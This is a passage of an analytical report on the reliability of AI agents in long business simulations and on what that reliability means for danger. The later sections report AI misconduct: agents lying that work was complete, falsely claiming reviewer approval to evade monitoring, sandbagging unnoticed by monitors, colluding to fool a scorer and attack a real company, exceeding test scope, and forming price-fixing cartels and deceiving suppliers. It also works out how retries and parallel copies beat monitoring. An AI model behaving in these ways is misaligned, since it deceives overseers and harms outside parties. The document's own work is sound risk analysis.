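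The formula covers only whether a run collapses. Profits can spread out for other reasons, such as compounding growth, even if every run survives.

### Variance across tasks and across repeats

Khanal and colleagues report a pattern that seems to fit this argument. They sorted tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. The average success rate of their ten models fell from 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 52% on tasks of 2 hours or more. They then divided each model's variance on the two longer groups by its variance on the two shorter groups. The four strongest models had ratios of 2.37 or more and the others had ratios of 1.26 or less, so Khanal and colleagues call a high ratio a sign of capability.

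The paper describes the ratio as a measure of run-to-run variability but defines it as variance across tasks. The fourth column of this table shows what *p*(1 − *p*) alone would predict from the success rates.

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Predicted ratio | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
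| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The predictions are close, so the ratio adds little information beyond the success rates. It is high for the strongest models because they almost never fail on the shorter tasks, which makes the denominator small. It also doesn't show whether a model solved the same tasks every time or different ones on each attempt. Khanal and colleagues could find that out by calculating the variance across their three repeats of each task and averaging it over all tasks.

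Their claim that reliability falls faster than it would under a constant risk of failure is also doubtful. For Qwen3 30B, they treat long tasks as about four times the length of short ones, so they raise its 75.8% success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. This gives a predicted 33% on long tasks, well above the 22% they observed. But short tasks take a person at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30, so long tasks are at least six times as long. With a factor of six, the predicted rate is 19%, below the observed rate.

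Comparisons with much longer tasks suggest instead that the hazard falls during a task. Very long tasks take at least four times as long as medium ones, so if the hazard were constant, the ten models' success rates on medium tasks would imply an average of at most 33% on very long tasks. The actual average was 52%. This is not proof, because the tasks also differ in kind. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a measure that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

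The error bars in HORIZON show the standard deviation over three runs of the same set of tasks. But each run's score is an average over the whole set, so an agent could solve one task in one run and a different one in the next without changing the error bars. Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between models narrows at the lengths where both mostly fail. This is a floor effect and doesn't show that the models have become equally reliable.

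### Whether better agents are more consistent

METR normally runs each task six times, so its data show how much results vary between runs of the same task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

If the mixed tasks have a 50% chance of success on average, the overall success rate is also 50%, and two-thirds of all failures come from tasks that the agent never solves. Rerunning the agent would help only with the other third. If every mixed task had exactly a 50% chance of success, an agent that had just solved one of the tasks would have about an 83% chance of solving it again, compared with its overall average of 50%. Six attempts can still miss rare failures, since an agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task would succeed six times in a row 74% of the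 time.

METR's data as a whole shows the same tendency. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the uncertainty about whether an agent will complete a task is therefore uncertainty about the task. Someone who has seen the agent succeed at a particular task can predict its next attempt at that task better than they could from its average success rate alone.

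More capable agents are not reliably more consistent. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton dashboard from Rabanser and colleagues' reliability project, compares 13 agents on simulated airline customer service. Its consistency score combines whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. The most accurate agent, with 83.1% of its answers correct, was also the most consistent, at 0.82. But an agent with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.76, the same as one with 80.8%, and the least consistent agent, at 0.62, had 65.4% accuracy.

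Across the 13 agents, the correlation between accuracy and consistency is about 0.3. With so few agents, it would have to exceed 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. The *p*(1 − *p*) argument explains part of the weak correlation, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time scores as consistent. The scores for steps and resources also varied much less between agents, all lying between 0.70 and 0.89, than outcome consistency, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.77. Two runs can take similar steps and use similar resources but end differently, so measuring how often an agent fails requires checking the outcomes of repeated runs.

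## How notes, context and harness change the failure rate

When a newer model collapses less often than an older one, some of the improvement may come from the harness, because developers improve their harnesses too. Several research groups have kept the model fixed and changed its notes, history or whole harness. In some of these tests, the failure rate changed as much as it might between model generations.

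### Memory in the original Vending-Bench

GPT-4o mini did worse at running a business when it could see more of its history. Backlund and Petersson found this in one of two tests of whether agents lose track of their business after a few months because they run out of memory. They gave the model the latest 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its history, with five runs at each setting. Agents with a short history did not make up for it by using their note-taking tools more.

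The evidence is weak. Only two of the five runs at the standard 30,000 tokens made a profit, so one or two lucky runs could change the order. With a longer history, the agent forgets less but has more text to search for the facts it needs. The experiment measured only the net result of these two effects, in one small model.

Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling. If a full memory caused the failures, models whose memory filled later should have kept selling longer. Across the averages of nine models, the correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

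That low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and took 111 days to fill its memory. Its mean and lowest scores are identical, so its figures may come from one run. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even that does not prove that full memories cause failures, because an agent that takes more actions per day fills its memory in fewer days and also reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

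Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling, on average, well before their memories were full, so lost messages probably did not cause their failures. The other seven models stopped after their memories had filled. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot be the only cause, because the input had stopped growing by then. That is a fair conclusion about long inputs, but it does not rule out forgetting, which starts only when the memory is full. Five of the seven models stopped selling within 15 days of that point, so the loss of an important early message could have caused their failures. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled.

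### Notes in YC-Bench

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a startup for a simulated year with $200,000. An agent sees only its latest 20 turns, but it can write notes on a scratchpad. The harness adds the scratchpad to the agent's instructions on every turn, so the agent cannot forget to look up its notes, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Vending-Bench. About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a task from one of them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet, so the agent has to notice whose tasks keep failing.

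He et al. ran 12 models in three worlds each and called scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each ended with more than $1 million on average and wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns. Eight of the other nine models wrote fewer than one. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between notes and money is 0.66.

Among the nine models below the top three, it drops to 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns but averaged $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 0.2, averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt.

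The correlation also does not show that notes caused the success. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inspected tasks more often than they accepted them, so a careful model may both take notes and make better choices. Even without notes on a dishonest client, agents could look up that client's past successes and failures with a single command, and they were instructed to do so. To test whether notes help, researchers could switch off the scratchpad in half of a model's runs, or give a weak model a strong model's notes.

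### Correct notes that agents ignored

On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a task on time, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Over the run, it averaged more than seven tasks at once. Employees divide their time between their tasks, so a job that takes 20 hours on its own takes 140 hours when the same people split their time equally among seven. Early in the run, Sonnet also stopped updating its notes, which still listed its balance as $152,000 when it was $3,000 in debt.

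The harness may be partly responsible, because every agent had instructions to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicted Sonnet's own rule. Opus 4.6 had the same instructions and averaged two tasks at once, so the conflict does not explain the whole difference.

Grok 4.20 wrote that it had enough money left for one month. When it had enough for only six more days, it accepted a task from a client whose previous tasks had all failed. It also left another task unfinished for 81 days without cancelling it. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted a task from a client on its own blacklist.

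He and colleagues conclude that an agent has to perceive a problem, record it, retrieve the record and act on it consistently, and that different models fail at different steps. *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents*, an article by Letta, which makes memory software, also treats storing information and using it as separate abilities. According to Letta, weaker models tend to answer from what is already in their context, while stronger ones first look for more. YC-Bench's harness retrieves the notes automatically, so Sonnet's and Grok's failures must have come from not acting on them.

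### How much history helps

He and colleagues also tested four models with their latest 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns in context, with three runs at each setting. Three of the models did best with 30 turns and much worse with more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30, it issued fewer commands per turn and never learned to accept, assign and start a task in a single turn, so it completed less than 40% as much work as it did with 20.

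GPT-5.4 Mini improved the most, earning 123% more with 30 turns of history than with 20, but two of its three runs at 20 turns went bankrupt, so its average there depended almost entirely on the third. One more surviving run could have doubled that average. The results still give reason to doubt that a longer history always makes an agent more reliable, and they suggest that a fixed history length can favour one model over another.

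### The same models in Claude Code and Codex

Chen and colleagues wrote their own harness for CEO-Bench after two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, failed to manage the context reliably over 500 days. Their harness wipes the history every week, but the agent can still consult its memory file, its other files and the company's database.

Chen and colleagues then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding harnesses made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' instructions, which are written for software engineering, caused this. A programming agent can stop when the program works, but an agent running a company has to attend to it every week. The researchers could not fully inspect the harnesses, so another feature, such as how the harnesses shorten the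 history, may also have contributed.

The size of the financial loss is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's results already varied widely in the standard harness, so its poor result in Codex could be bad luck. The drop in turns per day is better evidence that the harness changed how the agents worked.

Similarly, in Lehmann and Vahdati's puzzle-game tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied far more between the harnesses it had written for itself than between repeated runs with the same harness.

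### Memory and procedures in EnterpriseArena

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, a simulator in which an agent manages a lending company's finances for up to 132 months and fails as soon as cash falls below zero. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 enquiries before choosing to request new funding, close the accounts or do nothing. Funding takes one to six months to arrive, so it is usually too late to request it once money is short. Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months. Larger models were not reliably better, and one with 9 billion parameters clearly beat a related model with 397 billion.

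*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the simulator to compare a baseline agent, which had no past experience to draw on, with three ways of supplying that experience. RAP retrieved records of similar earlier runs, and MemoryBank retrieved summaries of them. The third method used a procedural graph, a map of the steps in a task with advice on when to move from one to the next and what to avoid. After every action, the software found the agent's place on the map, and a second call to the same model turned the nearby entries into advice that the agent could follow or ignore.

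The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 132 months. Each figure comes from 50 runs, ten times as many as in most of the business simulations.

| Model | Baseline | Past runs (RAP) | Summaries (MemoryBank) | Procedural graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26% | 28% | 16% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 6% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

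The graph clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived in 17 runs instead of three. If the graph made no difference, an increase that large would occur about 0.04% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast each survived in seven more runs with the graph, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Summaries worked almost as well as the graph for Sonnet. Grok survived less often with summaries than without them, but that difference could easily be chance.

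Lu and colleagues publish excerpts from three Grok runs in the same simulated world. In month 31, the baseline agent had $14.2 million and had just lost $7.4 million in a month, but it saw no risk of bankruptcy. It asked for funding a month later, and by month 33 it had $683,000 left. The agent with summaries knew that its money was running out, but it requested $18 when it had reasoned that it needed $18 million. It also kept sending requests that the simulator rejected because an earlier one was still pending. The agent with the graph requested funding in month 27, received $28.8 million in month 30, immediately asked for more and survived to the end. One world cannot show how common these mistakes are, but the summaries evidently did not stop the agent from acting carelessly on correct information.

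Fewer bankruptcies sometimes came with a lower average score. With the graph, Sonnet's survival rate rose by 14 percentage points, but its average score, based mainly on revenue and cash, fell from $78.9 million to $70.4 million. The score counts only the months before a bankruptcy, so it hardly penalises an agent that grows fast and then fails.

### From no survivors to 17 out of 20

Gemini 3.5 Flash never survived in the main comparison. In a separate experiment with the same model, Lu and colleagues started from an almost empty graph and had a language model revise it over ten rounds, keeping a change only if survival in a set of validation runs did not fall. In 20 test runs with new seeds, the original agent never survived, and the agent with the final graph survived 17 times. The model did not change, so the whole improvement came from the harness.

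Most of the improvement came from the first revision of the graph, which told the agent to check its cash, forecast its needs, save a note and look at the market before deciding whether to raise money. After that revision, 14 of the 20 test runs survived. The second revision told the agent to read its saved notes at the start of each month, and the number rose to 16. The two extra survivors could be luck, although validation runs showed a larger gain, from nine survivors to 16.

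Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with this simulator, whereas an agent in a real company cannot practise the same decade several times. The simulator's three economic crises always begin in months 32, 59 and 112, so a graph based on practice runs could prepare the agent for them even in worlds with new seeds. A later revision also accounted for the software automatically moving to the next month after a funding request.

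A bad procedure can also make an agent fail more often. In a test of long conversations, a handwritten procedure graph lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 87.5% to 58.9%.

### Which failures notes can prevent

Notes are most useful for correct information that an agent will need after the original message has left its context. Examples include a wholesaler's email address, the name of a dishonest client and the date of a pending funding request. If the harness adds these notes to the context when they are needed, the agent does not have to look them up itself.

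Notes may prolong an agent's false belief, and they cannot correct it. If a vending agent wrongly writes down that its business has closed, it will read the same mistake every day. It needs to check an outside record, such as the email that finally corrected the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent. A harness can prompt that check by showing the agent its latest stock and bank balance every morning.

If an agent reads a correct note and ignores it, more notes are unlikely to help. Developers can train a model to follow its own rules more consistently or have software enforce them. In YC-Bench, for example, a harness could block any task from a client on the agent's blacklist. That would have prevented Opus 4.6's lapse but would not have helped Grok 4.20 decide what to do with its last month of money.

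### Comparing generations of models

Changing the model and the harness together, as Project Vend did, hides how much each contributed. The EnterpriseArena results show this, although they compare models from different companies, not two generations of one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived in 6% of runs without the graph, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived in 58% with it, a difference of 52 percentage points. The model accounts for 38 of those points and the graph for 14 if the model is changed first, but the model accounts for only 24 and the graph for 28 if the graph is added first. The model's share of the improvement is therefore 73% or 46% depending on the order, and both figures are equally valid.

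To isolate the effect of the model, researchers have to keep the task, instructions, tools, length of history, note-taking system, simulated worlds, number of runs and amount of practice the same. Scores from the original Vending-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 cannot be compared this way because Andon Labs changed both the task and the note-taking tools. The Pokémon streams cannot be either, because Claude Opus 4.7 had screen tools that earlier models lacked. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues ran all 16 models in the same harness, so changes in the harness cannot explain the mixed record on bankruptcies.

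Using the same harness for every model can still favour one of them, as YC-Bench suggests, since the best history length differed between models. Researchers could therefore also report each model's results in a harness tuned for it, with the same tuning budget for every model and a final test in worlds not used for tuning. Results from the shared harness would show what changes when a user replaces only the model, and results from the tuned harnesses would show how reliable each model can become with the right software.

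## What unreliable runs imply about danger

An agent that can lose track of a vending machine within three weeks seems unlikely to carry out a crime that takes months. This is less reassuring if someone can cheaply restart the agent after it fails, and a failed run can itself do damage.

### The many-stages argument

The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous long project has many stages, and all of them have to succeed. For example, an agent might have to break into a company's network, steal money, rent computers with it and avoid detection throughout.
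2. Agents sometimes collapse or make serious mistakes, so any stage could fail.
3. One failed stage ends the project.
4. Long autonomous projects will therefore usually fail.

If each of *n* stages succeeds independently with probability *p*, the project succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A project with ten stages, each 90% likely to succeed, succeeds about 35% of the time.

| Chance of success per stage | Project with 10 stages | Project with 50 stages |
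|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The conclusion holds for agents that fail one stage in ten, but an agent that fails one stage in a hundred would usually complete a ten-stage project. Improvements of that size can come quickly. In EnterpriseArena, a better procedure alone raised one model's surviving runs from none to 17 out of 20.

Published risk assessments rely on a narrower version of the argument, about whether agents can keep a long operation secret. METR reviewed agents inside AI companies in early 2026 and, according to besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, judged that they were still not sophisticated enough to sustain long covert operations. The first claim in the safety case of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", though the report lists the possibility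 that this claim is wrong among its limitations. Hiding for months is harder than staying on task for months, so both judgements could be right even if agents never collapsed.

Agents have become much better at attacks with several steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into a simulated corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on AISI's hardest network, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate above about 78%, at 95% confidence. If the attack had ten equally difficult stages, the agent would need to succeed at each one at least 97.5% of the time to reach that rate. A longer project could still include stages that this test doesn't cover, such as raising money.

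### Retrying a failed stage

The third premise is the weakest, because many failures can be corrected. Suppose again that a project has ten stages and each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time. The table compares restarting the whole project after a failure with repeating only the failed stage.

| Attempts allowed | Restarting the whole project | Repeating the failed stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
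| 2 | 58% | 90% |
| 3 | 72% | 99% |

An agent that can repeat a stage as often as it needs to will eventually finish. It needs only about 11 attempts on average to complete all ten stages, so its unreliability adds about a tenth to its work.

Somebody has to notice that a stage failed before it can be repeated. Agents that have lost coherence are bad at noticing their failures. The vending agents, for example, blamed suppliers or criminals for their own mistakes. But a person can check on an agent once a week, compare its beliefs with its bank statement and restart it from a saved copy. The many-stages argument is therefore much less reassuring about people who use agents to do harm than about an agent that acts alone.

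### Running many copies

Someone can also start many agents at once and hope that one succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265. Twenty runs at that price would total $5,300, a small expense for a criminal who expects to steal much more.

Copies of the same model are rarely independent, though, because they have the same weaknesses. The three agents in this table are invented, and each succeeds in 10% of attempts on average.

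| Why attempts fail | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|
| Bad luck, independently in each attempt | 88% |
| Half of all targets are impossible for the agent, and it succeeds 20% of the time against the rest | 49% |
| Nine targets in ten are impossible for the agent, and it always succeeds against the rest | 10% |

In the last row, 19 of the 20 copies are wasted. Real agents often fail for the same reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 got stuck at the same boulder puzzles in Pokémon Red, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's network suggest that it lacked a skill the attack required. A person facing such an obstacle would do better to try a different model or solve that step themselves than run more copies.

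Copies can also help one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, which led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the others. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

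The calculation for 20 independent copies assumes that a failed attempt contributes nothing to the next one. When agents share what they learn, that assumption can make the group look weaker than it is.

### Alarms and irreversible steps

Failed attempts can also put other people on their guard. Suppose that an attacker makes up to 20 attempts, one after another, and each has a 10% chance of success. After each failure, there is a chance *d* that the victim notices and blocks all further attempts. An attempt fails unnoticed with probability *q* = 0.9 × (1 − *d*), and the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

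0.1 × (1 − *q*²⁰) ÷ (1 − *q*)

| Chance that a failure is noticed (*d*) | Chance that an attempt eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Good monitoring therefore removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts. It helps less when the attempts run at the same time, because an alarm can't prevent an attack that has already succeeded. The period METR examined in the Hugging Face case ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. By then, 700 agents had taken part.

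An agent may also get only one attempt at some stages. For example, GPT-5.5 could not undo its early overspending in E-Commerce Bench. If *r* of a project's stages allow only one attempt and the agent can repeat the others freely, the project succeeds with probability 0.9^*r*. That is 90% with one such stage and 73% with three, however many other stages there are. The sceptical argument should therefore count only the stages that an agent cannot repeat.

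Irreversible steps also make failed projects more harmful. If an agent publishes stolen medical records and then collapses before completing its plan, the records stay public. In its risk report, Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and argues that its safeguards would probably mitigate both.

### Whether the best, average or worst run matters

The best run is the right measure when failures matter little and one success is enough. Someone who had put up the $1 million for each of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs in CEO-Bench would have lost two companies and still almost quadrupled their money. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone commit a serious crime should likewise look at the best of many attempts.

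The average matters when the results of many runs add up. A chain of a thousand shops can cover the losses of a few bad ones with the profits of the rest, but the owner of a single shop can't, and so needs to know about the worst run. The same is true for anyone who gives an agent access to something irreplaceable.

An agent that is too unreliable to trust can therefore still be dangerous. If it succeeds 10% of the time, no sensible owner would leave it in charge of a business, but a criminal who could make 20 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once.

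### When the collapse itself does harm

A collapse is itself dangerous when the agent has real powers. If one run in 1,000 fails badly, a million runs will produce about 1,000 bad failures. A developer who tests the agent 100 times before release has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure.

The harm these failures do depends mainly on what the agent can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI and Claude 3.5 Haiku's legal threats did no harm because the inboxes were simulated. With a real email account, both agents would have sent their messages to real people.

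A few failures may also account for nearly all the damage. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 failures cost $100 each and the other one costs $10 million. The total is about $10.1 million, and 99% of it comes from one run. Averaged over all one million runs, the loss is about $10 per run, which a company could easily mistake for a minor expense.

There is little data on how often this happens in practice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports by people whose agents misbehaved. A language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a run that went well. A failure rate also can't be calculated from the collection, because it doesn't include the number of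 successful runs.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) blogged about an agent failing in ordinary use, quoting a developer whose team had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The agent secured the insecure parts of the product by switching them off, until every feature was disabled. It had marked the features to be turned on again later, so the team could probably undo the damage. A single anecdote doesn't show how often Astra does this.

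### How rare the serious incidents were

The best-documented serious incidents of 2026 happened during security tests, but they affected real people and companies. They were not all rare deviations.

About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. The share of all tested agents would be lower if some never found the board, but 700 attackers are too many for the attack to have come from a few derailed runs. The agents also stayed coherent enough to pursue a complicated goal together for days.

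In another case, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 35%. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards used in its generally available models, so the rate does not apply to ordinary customers.

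The rate for a third group of incidents depends almost entirely on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases but no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million.

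All four cases came from tests built by one partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it to the internet by mistake. The incidents were rare mainly because that mistake was rare, so neither figure is the chance that Claude will break into a real system when it has the opportunity. Estimating that chance would require dividing by the number of runs with the same mistake.

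Agents that see one another's work can also go wrong together. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, in which agents could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

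If agents share a workspace, a failure rate of one in 1,000 may mean no failures for months and then hundreds at once, rather than isolated failures at a steady rate.

### Incompetence and misconduct

An agent is incompetent when it tries to do what its user wants and fails, and it commits misconduct when it deceives someone or breaks a rule to reach a goal. The same run can contain both. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. It could not get one of them to work, which was incompetence. It then deleted the test and committed misconduct by telling the user that the conversion was complete.

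Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, and in about 2% they seriously evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own staff, so other users may see different rates.

Misconduct can also look like incompetence. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model did worse on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Anyone who saw only the scores would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

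An agent that collapses less often can do more harm, because it completes more of the harmful plans it starts. Suppose that an old model starts a harmful plan in 20% of runs and completes 30% of those plans, while a new model starts one in 10% of runs and completes 90%. The share of runs that end in a completed harmful plan rises from 6% to 9%, even though the new model starts fewer. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI makes the related point that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

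### Price fixing and deception in vending simulations

Andon Labs measures profits in its business simulations and also looks for misconduct. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Fable 5 played five of these games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Andon Labs found that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 did not.

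Because five games is a small sample, the company did 24 more runs in other simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, Fable 5 would lead by at least this much about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to form them. There is much stronger evidence that Fable 5 forms cartels often, since the 95% confidence interval for its rate starts at 47%.

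Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. But the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate prices was also more than twice as high.

In one run, Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also told a supplier about a lower offer from a competitor that did not exist. It was still coherent when it did these things. Its Vending-Bench 2 results all fell within a fairly narrow band, so a reader who looked only at the spread of its balances would have considered it dependable.

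Fable 5's misconduct did not bring it success, and it came last of the three in the arena. Good behaviour does not always come with good results either. Andon Labs found no sign in Opus 4.8 of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7.

Later models misbehaved in other ways. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a game in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The models had been coordinating their prices, so some of these breaches may have been good for customers. The Japanese technology site TechFeed adds that Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while Kimi's two rivals undercut Kimi's prices. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Opus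 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic measured deception with its own standard tests, not over a year of competition.

By September, the cartels had disappeared. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 and found that none of them fixed prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments behind a written policy. GPT-6 Sol had the second-highest average that Andon Labs had recorded at the time, so it was clearly competent enough to run the business.

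### Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

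GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The table compares four other models' cheating rates with their average balances in Vending-Bench 2.

| Model | Average balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Runs with cheating in Gray Swan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 4.1% |
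| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 4.1% |

An agent that often collapsed early in the year could hardly average more than $9,000, so all four models can keep a business going for a long time. However, Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as Opus 5.5.

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence intervals are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top of the ranking therefore mean little, although chance cannot explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would also score 4%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

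Even the lowest cheating rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's, would matter over many runs. If real tasks resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, the model would cheat in about 8,000 of every million runs.

Other tests give very different rates. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of programming tasks. The same model ranked in the top ten in Vending-Bench 2 and did not go bankrupt. Measured rates also depend on how cheating is detected. AISI uses a language model to search the records of its cybersecurity tests for cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

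### How prompts and awareness of tests affect misconduct

The vending agents had a strong incentive to misbehave. Their instructions told them to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company's tests for Anthropic, an arena prompt also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. A shop owner who asked the agents to deal honestly would probably see less deception.

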